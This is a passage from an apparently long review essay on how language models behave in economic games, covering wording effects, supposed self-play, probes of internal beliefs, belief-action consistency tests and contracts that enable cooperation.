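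Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises work partly by making models less likely to draw on the research literature. They also designed the stories to imply increasing social distance between the players. Some of their yen prompts replaced the acquaintance with a best friend, which provides a small test of social distance. Among the four models whose offers varied, this change had no significant effect, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 11 percentage points. Asking OLMo 2 to explain its answer had a much larger effect, reducing its offer in the yen story by 21 points.

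Ownership may be a better explanation. In the original prompt, a pot "must be divided between us", while in the disguised versions the yen already belong to the traveller and the building to the landlord. Many people would share a windfall but see no obligation to sell their belongings at a discount. The disguised versions also cast the model as an adviser, who would be giving away a client's money rather than its own. A fair-minded agent could therefore offer less in these stories without being inconsistent.

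Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a lot of trial and error to find disguises that worked. Their results show that some stories with the same payoffs change offers, but not how much a typical story would change them.

A smaller change in their original game is easier to interpret. One version tells the model to divide a pot "between us", so the user receives the offer. Another says "You are Player A", and Player B receives the offer. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16% of the pot in the first version and 44% in the second, while Mistral Small 3.2 offered 29% and 51%. Neither version gives the model a goal. The difference in offers could reflect different concern for the user and a fictional player, or just the phrasing. Replacing the user with a named third person would help separate these explanations.

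### Playing against a supposed copy

An agent may have good reason to act differently if it thinks its partner is a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this in a 20-round public goods game. Two agents each received 10 points per round, and every contributed point returned 0.8 points to each of them. A selfish agent expects to lose 0.2 points for each point it contributes if it treats its partner's contribution as fixed, but to gain 0.6 if it expects a copy to match its contribution. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count such a match when its choice doesn't cause the other's. But in a repeated game, contributing can also cause the partner to give more later.

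An agent that cares equally about both players should contribute everything, because each point it contributes adds 0.6 to their combined total. Learning that its partner is a copy of itself gives it no reason to contribute less.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told the agents either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The table shows how many more points per round agents contributed when told they were playing themselves, in games where both agents had the same instructions. The first number comes from the first experiment and the second from a repeat with reworded prompts.

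| Model | No goal | Told to prioritise the group | Told to prioritise itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51, 0.30 | −2.25, −0.47 | 2.98, 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47, 0.18 | −0.44, −0.26 | 3.25, 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.19, −0.17 | −1.10, 0.35 | 1.96, −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | 0.11, −0.40 | −2.83, −0.08 | 2.64, −0.63 |

When agents had no assigned goal, the partner's supposed identity changed their contributions by at most about half a point. The large effects appeared when agents had assigned goals, and most of them nearly disappeared or changed sign in the second experiment. Long and Teplica conclude that the effects persisted in a weaker form, but the table supports this only for some models and instructions.

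In the first experiment, selfish agents contributed more when their partner was supposedly a copy of themselves, which makes sense if they expected the copy to match them. Agents told to prioritise the group contributed less to a supposed copy, which this expectation doesn't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these agents may have been wary of a partner as capable as themselves.

The second experiment reworded the prompts, stopped requiring agents to explain their reasoning, and stopped reminding them every round of the rules and their partner's identity. Those reminders may have affected play in the first experiment. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted seven of them and seemed to interpret them as a growing emphasis on competition. The new prompts told agents in one condition that they were playing "against another AI" and called it "your opponent", while agents in the other condition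 were told they were playing "with" a named model. This wording, rather than the partner's identity, could explain some of the remaining difference.

A third experiment used four real copies of the same model. When prompted to prioritise mutual benefit, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round if it was told the others were copies, the opposite of the earlier effect. The group was also larger, so we can't attribute the reversal to the agents now being told the truth.

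### Reasoning before choosing

Whether a model reasons before it answers can also change its moves, even if the game stays the same. These are the numbers of times, out of 100, that the models in Li and Shirado's study cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 96 | 3 |
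| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 100 | 96 |

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training. Li and Shirado therefore also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned in a one-round public goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps. That is a 63-point difference within one model, compared with a 76-point gap between GPT-4o answering directly and o1 in the same game. Since reasoning can produce a difference almost as large as the gap between the models, different values may not explain the whole gap.

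The reasoning steps may have led GPT-4o to give itself a goal, as well as helping it work out the consequences. The prompt gave no goal and described preferable strategies as uncertain, but in one trial GPT-4o's last step included ensuring its self-interest. Li and Shirado could test whether the goal matters by supplying steps that work out everyone's payoffs without mentioning any goal.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with reasoning as without it, so reasoning doesn't always make models selfish. But cooperation was always Option A, so the model's high cooperation rates may partly reflect a bias toward that option's label or position.

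### Can an agent care what an action is called?

One could conclude from these results that models have no stable preferences to measure. If Phi 4 gives more than another model under one story and less under a new one, a measure of its concern for others partly reflects the prompt. Cook and colleagues cite several papers that question whether models have stable preferences, but they describe models' preferences in the dictator game as consistent, partly because the size of the pot made no difference to the offers. A model that always split the pot evenly would also pass that test, just as it would pass GARP.

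The other response is that people's choices also depend on wording, and economists still attribute preferences to them. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers changed the wording and kept the payoffs the same. People cooperated at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In ultimatum games, they turned down offers more often when doing so was described as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was described as "reducing the proposer's payoff".

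The names in the prisoner's dilemma could have changed what people expected from their partners. In another experiment, one person chose between equal payoffs for three people and a larger but unequal total. Expectations are a much less plausible explanation there, because nobody else made a choice. More people chose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more chose the equal payoffs when they were labelled "more fair". Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility can depend on how an action is described as well as on its payoffs, and call such preferences language-based. Some wording effects are less certain. For example, studies have found mixed results on whether people are more generous when the dictator game describes taking money instead of giving it.

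One formula that Capraro and colleagues discuss, from the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, makes this idea precise:

U = value of own payoff + γ × N.

Here N is how socially appropriate people consider the action, and γ is how much the agent cares about that. Suppose an agent has a γ of 2, values each point at 1, and knows its partner will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. With invented ratings for N, its utilities would be:

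| Names of the options | Ratings | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 and −0.2 | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 |
| "Cooperate" and "cheat" | 0.8 and −0.8 | 3 + 1.6 = 4.6 | 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 |

The agent defects under the first set of names and cooperates under the second, though γ and the payoffs are the same. Its preferences are stable, but they are about more than the payoffs.

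If researchers choose the ratings after seeing the moves, this theory can fit any change in behaviour, including a habit of picking Option A. Krupka and Weber avoided this problem by having people rate each action and rewarding them for matching the most common rating. For a language model, the ratings could come from people or from separate conversations with the model.

Capraro and colleagues point out that what others approve of can differ from what someone personally thinks is right. A vegan may know that most people find steak acceptable and still pay more for a vegan meal. Researchers should therefore ask for ratings of both.

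### What would decide between the two views

Researchers could write 20 versions of one game, collect appropriateness ratings for each, estimate γ from half of the versions, and use that estimate to predict moves in the other half. The agent should know its partner's move in every version, so that differences in its own moves can't come from different expectations about the partner.

If the ratings predict the moves, the agent has a preference that depends on language in a regular way. Two descriptions with the same ratings should then lead to the same moves, and swapping the letters should have no effect. If swapping the letters matters as much as replacing "B" with "cheat", or if the ratings don't predict the moves, the sceptics are probably right about that model in that game, though other models could give different results.

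Researchers could also vary the reward for defecting. The agent in the example should start defecting when exploiting its partner earns it more than 6.2 points if the actions are called "cooperate" and "cheat", or more than 3.8 points if they are called A and B. If it switched near both thresholds, that would be good evidence that it makes a stable trade-off between points and appropriateness, since a simple association between "cheat" and refusal wouldn't predict those thresholds.

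An experiment by Cook and colleagues offers limited evidence that something stable lies behind models' responses to different wordings. They measured how models' internal activations differed between currency-trading prompts that asked for a rational agent and ones that asked for a fair agent. Adding or subtracting this difference while the models played the ordinary dictator game shifted offers towards zero or an even split, and a very strong intervention moved even Gemma 3 towards equality. The currency-trading and dictator-game descriptions therefore seem to involve some of the same internal features. But the intervention may have worked by making the models follow an implicit instruction to be fair or rational. In that case, the result shows that the models can represent fairness in both settings, but not how much they value it by default.

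## When words and moves disagree, is the cause a wrong belief or faulty reasoning?

An agent can have stable preferences, describe them accurately and still make moves that seem to contradict them. Two steps lie between its preferences and its move. In the belief step, it estimates what the other players will do or what they are hiding. In the action step, it uses that estimate and the payoffs to choose a move. Experiments have found failures in both. Some open-weight models have the information they need to choose well but don't use it, while more capable models act more consistently with the beliefs they report.

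### How each step can fail

Take the agent with α = β = 0.6 from earlier, which should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if it thinks its partner is more than 80% likely to cooperate. Suppose the partner in fact cooperates 90% of the time:

| | Agent's belief | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps work | 90% | Cooperates |
| Belief step fails | 60% | Defects |
| Action step fails | 90% | Defects |
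| Both steps fail | 60% | Cooperates |

The agent values the outcomes the same way in every row. In the last row, its two mistakes cancel out and produce a sensible move, so a researcher has to measure the belief as well as the move to tell whether both steps worked.

### Reading beliefs from internal states

The simplest way to measure a belief is to ask for it, but the answer may leave out information that the model has. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore also looked for beliefs in models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three kinds of game:

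| Game | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games, in which two players choose A or B each round | How often the opponent, which follows a fixed rule, picks each option |
| A poker variant with three players and 20 cards | Which card an opponent holds |
| The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word and each gives a one-word clue | Who doesn't know the word or, for that player, what the word is |

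For the matrix games, they recorded the activations just before the model chose in 4,000 games. They used 65% of the games to fit a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to estimate the hidden fact. They then tested the probe on other games and compared its estimates with the model's own answers to a direct question.

The probes were more accurate than the spoken answers for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the uninformed player. The spoken answers were more accurate for the fifth, the secret word, where Sobotka and colleagues couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

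This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of correct answers while the models got no feedback. If a model's spoken estimates were always too cautious, for example, a probe could correct for that but the model couldn't. Fitting a similar correction to the spoken answers first would make the comparison fairer.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading what the model has computed. To check, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula directly to the numbers in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task that requires little more than counting past moves. It was close to chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so for these the activations did contain something the model had computed.

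A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by shifting the activations in the direction the probe had identified, as if the model had changed its belief about its opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the result was close to chance. The "internal belief" they describe is therefore information the model could use, not necessarily a probability that guides its choice.

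### Learning too slowly from a partner's moves

The beliefs that the probes read also became less responsive to new evidence as games went on. When an opponent could be one of two types, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires:

change in log odds = log(chance of the move from type 1 / chance of the move from type 2).

By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the actual and ideal changes was less than half its initial value. The actual changes also became too small.

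An invented example shows how this could affect cooperation. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a reliable type that cooperates 90% of the time or an unreliable type that cooperates 30% of the time. Each cooperative move should triple the odds that the partner is reliable. These are the chances that an agent should give to cooperation in the next round, and the chances it would give if it reacted to each move half as strongly:

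| Cooperative moves seen | Correct updating | Half-strength updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 80.3% |

An agent that considers only the current round and has the 80% threshold will start cooperating after its partner makes two cooperative moves if it updates correctly, but only after three if it reacts half as strongly. A partner that gave up after two rounds would wrongly conclude that the slower agent didn't want to cooperate.

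### Information that doesn't reach the move

In the matrix games, the best reply to the belief the probe read from the model would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of cases. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because Sobotka and colleagues compared the best reply with the probabilities the model gave to both options. A model that was 99% likely to choose the better option would still count as having lost something.

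The size of the loss is stronger evidence that the models could report a belief about the opponent and then fail to choose well given that belief. Llama's choices captured only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The conclusion also held when only the model's most likely option was counted, and when its stated beliefs were used instead of the probe.

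But many of these games didn't require a belief about the opponent's move. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, option B earns the agent 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and option A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. They drew the payoffs at random, so about half of their games should have an option like this. A model that chooses badly in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs rather than to use its belief. Reporting the two kinds of game separately would show how much of the loss comes from each failure.

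Concern for their opponents can't explain the models' preference for the letter A, because the random payoffs made A and B equally likely to be the kinder option. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply to the belief read by the probe, but they gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was the best reply. After the researchers changed the labels, the bias followed the letter A rather than the option listed first. Concern for opponents might still explain some of the lost points. The prompt said that all players wanted to maximise their points, but earlier sections showed that models don't always follow an assigned goal perfectly.

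The prompt also included an instruction to reply with only a letter, which left models little room to work out the answer in writing. The problem may be smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, the gap largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

### Two tests of a reported belief

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't provide for their most capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that need only the model's answers, its decisions and the true facts.

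Two tests compare an agent's reported belief about a fact with its actions. The first tests sufficiency. If the report contains everything the agent knows about the fact, we shouldn't be able to learn anything more about the fact from the agent's action. The second tests monotonicity. As the reported probability rises, the agent should shift steadily towards the actions that are more valuable if the fact is true. Neither test requires the researcher to know what the agent wants, and both allow for noisy choices, including those that follow the logit rule.

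Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to medical diagnoses, but they could also work in a game. An agent could play many one-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with clues about what the partner will do. The researcher would ask for the probability of cooperation in one copy of the conversation and for a move in another. Suppose the agent reports 70% in 100 of these games, with the following invented results:

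| Agent's move | Games | Games in which the partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 50 | 45 |
| Defected | 50 | 25 |

The agent's reports fail the sufficiency test because they leave out a difference between partners that its moves reflected. The agent cooperated with partners who cooperated 90% of the time and defected against partners who cooperated 50% of the time. The reports still look perfectly accurate because the partner cooperated in 70 of the 100 games overall.

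For the monotonicity test, the researcher would check whether the agent cooperates more often when it reports 90% than when it reports 70%, and more often at 70% than at 50%. An agent that always defects would behave the same way at every level, so the researcher could learn nothing about its beliefs from its moves. A coordination game would work better, because even a selfish agent's best option depends on what its partner does.

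The tests also assume that the agent's utility depends on its action and the hidden fact, but not on the clues. A clue that the partner was helpful in the past can violate this assumption, because the agent may want to reward the partner as well as expect it to cooperate. If helpful partners also cooperate more than the agent realises, its moves will contain information about the hidden fact that its reported belief lacks, even though it reported that belief honestly. A neutral clue, such as a signal that correctly predicts the partner's move 80% of the time, avoids this problem.

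In the medical experiments, models estimated the probability of a condition and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. The experiments covered four diagnostic tasks and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the model's action to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others.

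The monotonicity results were better. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with actions that sometimes did not change as the probability rose, and one, Llama on childhood fever, clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues note that passing both tests would not prove that a report is sincere, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

### Capable models are more consistent

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which shares an author with the previous study, provides more favourable evidence. Models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and finding the werewolf in transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Three questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote a player out.

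The study then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some answers predicted the others well. When two cases had different outcomes, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

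This doesn't contradict Sobotka and colleagues' results, because a predictable agent can still choose badly. Imagine a Werewolf player that votes someone out whenever its suspicion exceeds 30%, although a 50% threshold would give it the best chance of winning. Its threshold would predict its votes perfectly, but it would win less often than it could. Sobotka and colleagues estimated such thresholds from the models' decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, had thresholds close to those in the instructions, while weaker models often had higher thresholds when the same decision was presented as a bet.

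The study also found that beliefs and moves might seem to disagree only because the agent reasoned differently before each answer. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. If a researcher asks for a belief in one copy of a conversation and a move in another, the copies may therefore reach different beliefs. It would be better to let the agent reason once, then copy the conversation and ask both questions. The study covered only single decisions, so we don't know whether a belief predicts a series of moves as well as it predicts one.

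### Comparing written reasoning with moves

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also check whether its move follows from what it wrote. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, using games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and get that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for choosing exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 extra for choosing 1 less.

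A player that ignores its opponent picks 70. One that expects 70 picks 68, which earns 92 points. One that expects 68 picks 66, and so on down to 50. The model's move therefore implies a number of reasoning steps, and its written prediction of the opponent's move shows how many steps it described.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the depth of reasoning the models wrote down was nearly identical to the depth their moves implied. Sonnet 4.6 picked the right number only 49% of the time in this game, but it was within one step 99% of the time. When it missed, it usually stopped one step too early, so it had the wrong belief about its opponent but responded correctly to that belief.

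The models were often less accurate when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. In a game about dividing 20 points, they chose the expected answer less than 3% of the time. That result may be due more to the scoring than to the models, because Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with some random variation but counted only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct.

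In that game, each player claims between 1 and 20 points. If the claims add up to more than 20, only the player with the lower claim gets points, equal to 80% of its claim. If the opponent's most likely claim is 18, the answer that counts as correct is 17. But according to the formula that generated the past moves, this opponent would claim 18 only about 43% of the time and something lower in nearly all other cases. So a claim of 17 would earn about 5.8 points on average, and a claim of 14 about 10.

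The same problem affects what looks like the clearest failure of the action step. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, models facing the deepest opponent usually predicted correctly that it would choose 52. The reply counted as correct was 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Choosing 70 guarantees 70 points, while choosing 50 earns 74 if the opponent chooses 52 and usually 50 if it doesn't. Choosing 50 is therefore better only if the opponent chooses 52 more than 83% of the time. By the same formula, the opponent would choose 52 about 76% of the time, so 70 was the better choice.

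We can't tell whether the models chose 70 for this reason. But a single predicted move doesn't show how likely a model thinks the other moves are, so a researcher who treats it as the model's whole belief may find faulty reasoning where there is none. The models should have been asked how likely each of the opponent's moves was.

### How a wrong belief can sustain itself

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied how beliefs form while a model reasons. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its opponents followed fixed rules, such as always cooperating or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The prompt instructed the model to consider its long-run interest and gave the chance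 of another round as 70%.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted a copy of the model and had it identify the opponent's rule and choose a move from lists of options. Changes in the belief about the rule predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief. The belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always cooperated, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The choice of move settled only near the end.

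Reasoning helped against four of the five opponents but hurt against tit-for-tat, where the average probability of choosing the best move, cooperation, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after it. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong rule, the model had identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning and then switched to another rule. It increasingly concluded that the opponent always defected.

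A model can conclude that its opponent always defects without making a mistake in reasoning. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat opponent and one that always defects have identical records. The model's own defections had removed the evidence that would have corrected its belief.

It could have recovered that evidence by cooperating once, giving up 1 point, and watching whether the opponent cooperated in the next round. With a 70% chance of another round after each one, this would be worthwhile even for a selfish agent that thought there was only about a 22% chance of facing tit-for-tat. An agent that defects without trying this may be pessimistic or planning badly, so we shouldn't assume it prefers mutual defection.

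Correct beliefs don't necessarily produce cooperation either. The model usually recognised an opponent that always cooperated, and then defected against it. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the opponent's rule only 26% of the time but still assigned defection, the best move, an average probability of 87%. The experiment used one fairly small model, so larger models might not behave the same way.

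### Interventions that separate the causes

Observing an agent's beliefs and moves doesn't rule out some of these explanations, so researchers also need to change what the agent knows. In an early example, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 coordinated poorly in Bach or Stravinsky, but did better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Asking for a prediction may have made GPT-4 form a belief it wouldn't otherwise have formed, or helped it use one it already had. Giving GPT-4 the prediction instead would help distinguish these explanations.

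Sobotka and colleagues tried something similar. They used a probe to read the models' beliefs, then wrote those beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced their bias towards the letter A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. If missing information had been the main problem, supplying it should have helped more.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, the independent researcher Teo (2026) told models from the older Qwen 2.5 family how much the other players in a public goods game contributed on average. For each extra token the others gave, the 32B model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, depending on the temperature, while the 1.5B model gave only 0.1 to 0.2 more. The larger model could evidently adjust to what others did, but in repeated games contributions stayed flat or rose, whereas people's usually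 fall. Teo concludes that the models don't update their beliefs between rounds. But if an agent's partners are copies that keep contributing the same amount, it has no reason to change its belief or its contribution.

A fuller test would put the same agent through several conditions. Suppose four agents all say that they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting their partner, but defect in 80 of 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The researcher could tell them that their partner is 90% likely to cooperate, or show them that it has already cooperated. In separate questions, the researcher could name a move by the partner and ask which reply leads to the outcome they said they prefer. The results might look like this:

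| | Pessimistic | Can't use probabilities | Confused about the rules | Prefers to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defections, partner's move unknown | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Defections, told 90% chance of cooperation | 10 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| Defections, shown that partner cooperated | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers to 100 questions about replies | 2 | 2 | 70 | 2 |

Only the last agent's moves are good evidence against what it said it wanted. The second agent might also not have believed the 90% figure, so the researcher should ask it, in a copy of the conversation, how likely it thinks cooperation is. Giving it figures of 50% and 70% as well would show whether its moves change at a sensible point.

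To rule out that an agent cooperates only to return a favour, the researcher could draw the partner's move at random and tell the agent so. The partner would still receive the payoffs but would have done nothing to earn a reward. If seeing a cooperative move then makes the agent cooperate, neither gratitude nor a guess about the partner can explain why.

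## When agents fail to cooperate, do they want different things?

Often they don't. Two agents can prefer the same outcome and still fail to reach it, because each would gain by abandoning it or because neither expects the other to choose it. Agents that want different things can also cooperate without difficulty. To tell whether conflicting preferences caused a failure, we need to know how the agents rank the outcomes they could have reached.

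### Two questions about a failure

A failure to cooperate is a preference conflict if there is no other reachable outcome that all the agents prefer to the one they reached. We can check this using the agents' utilities, inferred from their choices as described earlier.

If there is such an outcome, the group has an incentive problem when any agent would gain by departing from it alone. If no agent would, the group has a coordination failure.

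Suppose two agents with the same values both defect in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The diagnosis depends on what they value:

| What both agents value | Both cooperate | Agent defects alone | Agent cooperates alone | Both defect | Mutual defection is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | An incentive problem |
| Own points and equality (α = β = 0.6) | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 | A coordination failure |
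| Lead over partner | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | A preference conflict |

Two selfish agents both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would defect to get 5 instead of 3. Agents that dislike inequality, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, would keep cooperating because they value exploiting the partner at only 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. If both agents care only about their lead, no outcome is better for both than mutual defection, since one agent's lead is the other's deficit.

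As shown earlier, agents in the middle row need 80% confidence in their partner to cooperate. If neither agent has it, both can truthfully say that they want mutual cooperation and still defect. A researcher who compared their statements with their moves might wrongly report a contradiction.

Agents can want different things without being in conflict. If a selfish agent plays against one that dislikes inequality, both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Only the selfish agent would defect while the other cooperates, so the obstacle to cooperation is that agent's incentive to defect. Agents with identical preferences may still conflict, as they do when each wants to be ahead of the other.

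The test assumes that agents choose sensibly. An agent that counts both players' points equally does best by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so if two such agents defect, they have misunderstood the game or chosen badly.

The diagnosis can also depend on which estimates are used. This game is a coordination problem rather than an incentive problem if β is above 0.4. Lu and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4o (α = 0.04 and β = 0.61) would make it a coordination problem, in which each copy should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 53% likely to cooperate. The three models that Abels and colleagues studied gave their partners' payoffs almost no weight in games, so two of them playing this game would face an incentive problem.

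### Wanting to agree, but on different things

Some failures involve both poor coordination and a limited conflict of interest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models a version of Bach or Stravinsky, also known as battle of the sexes. If both players choose option A, one earns 10 points and the other 7. If both choose B, they swap payoffs. If they choose different options, both earn nothing.

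Players who choose different options have failed to coordinate, because both would prefer either match and neither would leave a match on its own. But they disagree about which match is better, and one of them loses 3 points if they move from one to the other. They would still disagree if both disliked inequality. With α = β = 0.6, the two matches are worth 8.2 and 5.2 to a player, so it still prefers the one that gives it more points.

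The conflict is small compared with what the players lose by failing to match. In one equilibrium, each player picks its favourite option with probability 10/17. They then match only 48% of the time and earn about 4.1 points each on average, while a player that gave way to an insistent partner would earn 7. If they took turns over repeated games, they would average 8.5 each.

Affonso reports that models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Each rate is an average over several games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. The rates therefore don't show how often agents failed to match when both wanted to.

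### What binding agreements reveal

An agent that defects because defection pays should behave differently if an agreement can change the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the unmodified, one-shot games, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

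A contract transfers points between players depending on their moves, without creating new points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a player that defects alone must give its partner 3 points. The defector then gets 2 and the cooperator 3. A player now earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting if its partner cooperates, or 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if its partner defects, so even a selfish agent should cooperate. Any transfer above 2 points would have this effect.

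A mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it. For example, it could cooperate if both agents delegate but defect if only one does, so an agent can delegate without risking being the only one to cooperate. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the agents proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning one.

The other changes were to repeat the game with the same partner, or to change partners every round and show each agent its new partner's record. In one version of the record, the agent also saw how its partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates:

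| Change to the game | Four social dilemmas | Stag hunt, average points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.67 |
| Same partner, repeated rounds | 59% | 4.79 |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | 4.96 |
| New partners, with longer chains of records | 23% | 4.89 |
| Mediator | 70% | 4.71 |
| Contract | 80% | 4.33 |

Contracts raised cooperation without changing the agents' goals, which suggests that the agents had failed to cooperate because of the games' incentives. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common. Cooperation became nearly universal with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but almost disappeared in the unmodified games. But the agents' selfish goal came from the prompt, so these results don't show why models fail to cooperate by default.

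A contract can fix a coordination failure as well as an incentive problem, so its success doesn't prove that the original problem was one of incentives. Two agents with α = β = 0.6 that didn't trust each other would have good reason to sign, because the payment protects an agent that cooperates alone.

In the stag hunt, two players can want the same outcome and still fail to cooperate. Each can hunt a stag, which has the highest payoff but requires both of them, or a hare, which is safer. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching, so the game has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that dislike inequality. Showing agents their partners' records nearly solved the stag hunt but helped much less in the social dilemmas. Contracts helped most in the dilemmas and least in the stag hunt.

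This fits the theory that agents in a coordination game mainly need a reason to expect others to cooperate, while selfish agents in a dilemma need a reason not to defect. But contracts should have worked in the stag hunt too, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only 3.53 points each with them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

The poor results with partners' records in the dilemmas weren't inevitable either. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator got 1 point more than under mutual cooperation, and if both defected, each got 1 point less. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and records covered three rounds. If others refused to cooperate with anyone who had recently defected, a defector would gain 1 point immediately and lose about 2 on average over the next three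 rounds. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate if it expects others to punish defectors, but defect if it expects everyone to defect regardless.

Records therefore turned the incentive problem into something closer to a coordination problem, and the models mostly failed to solve it. They defected against 80–100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which weakened the reward for cooperating.

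Contracts can also leave a conflict over who pays whom, because an agreement that makes cooperation worthwhile for everyone can still divide the gains unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% on the scale in the table, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, though its results varied a lot, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

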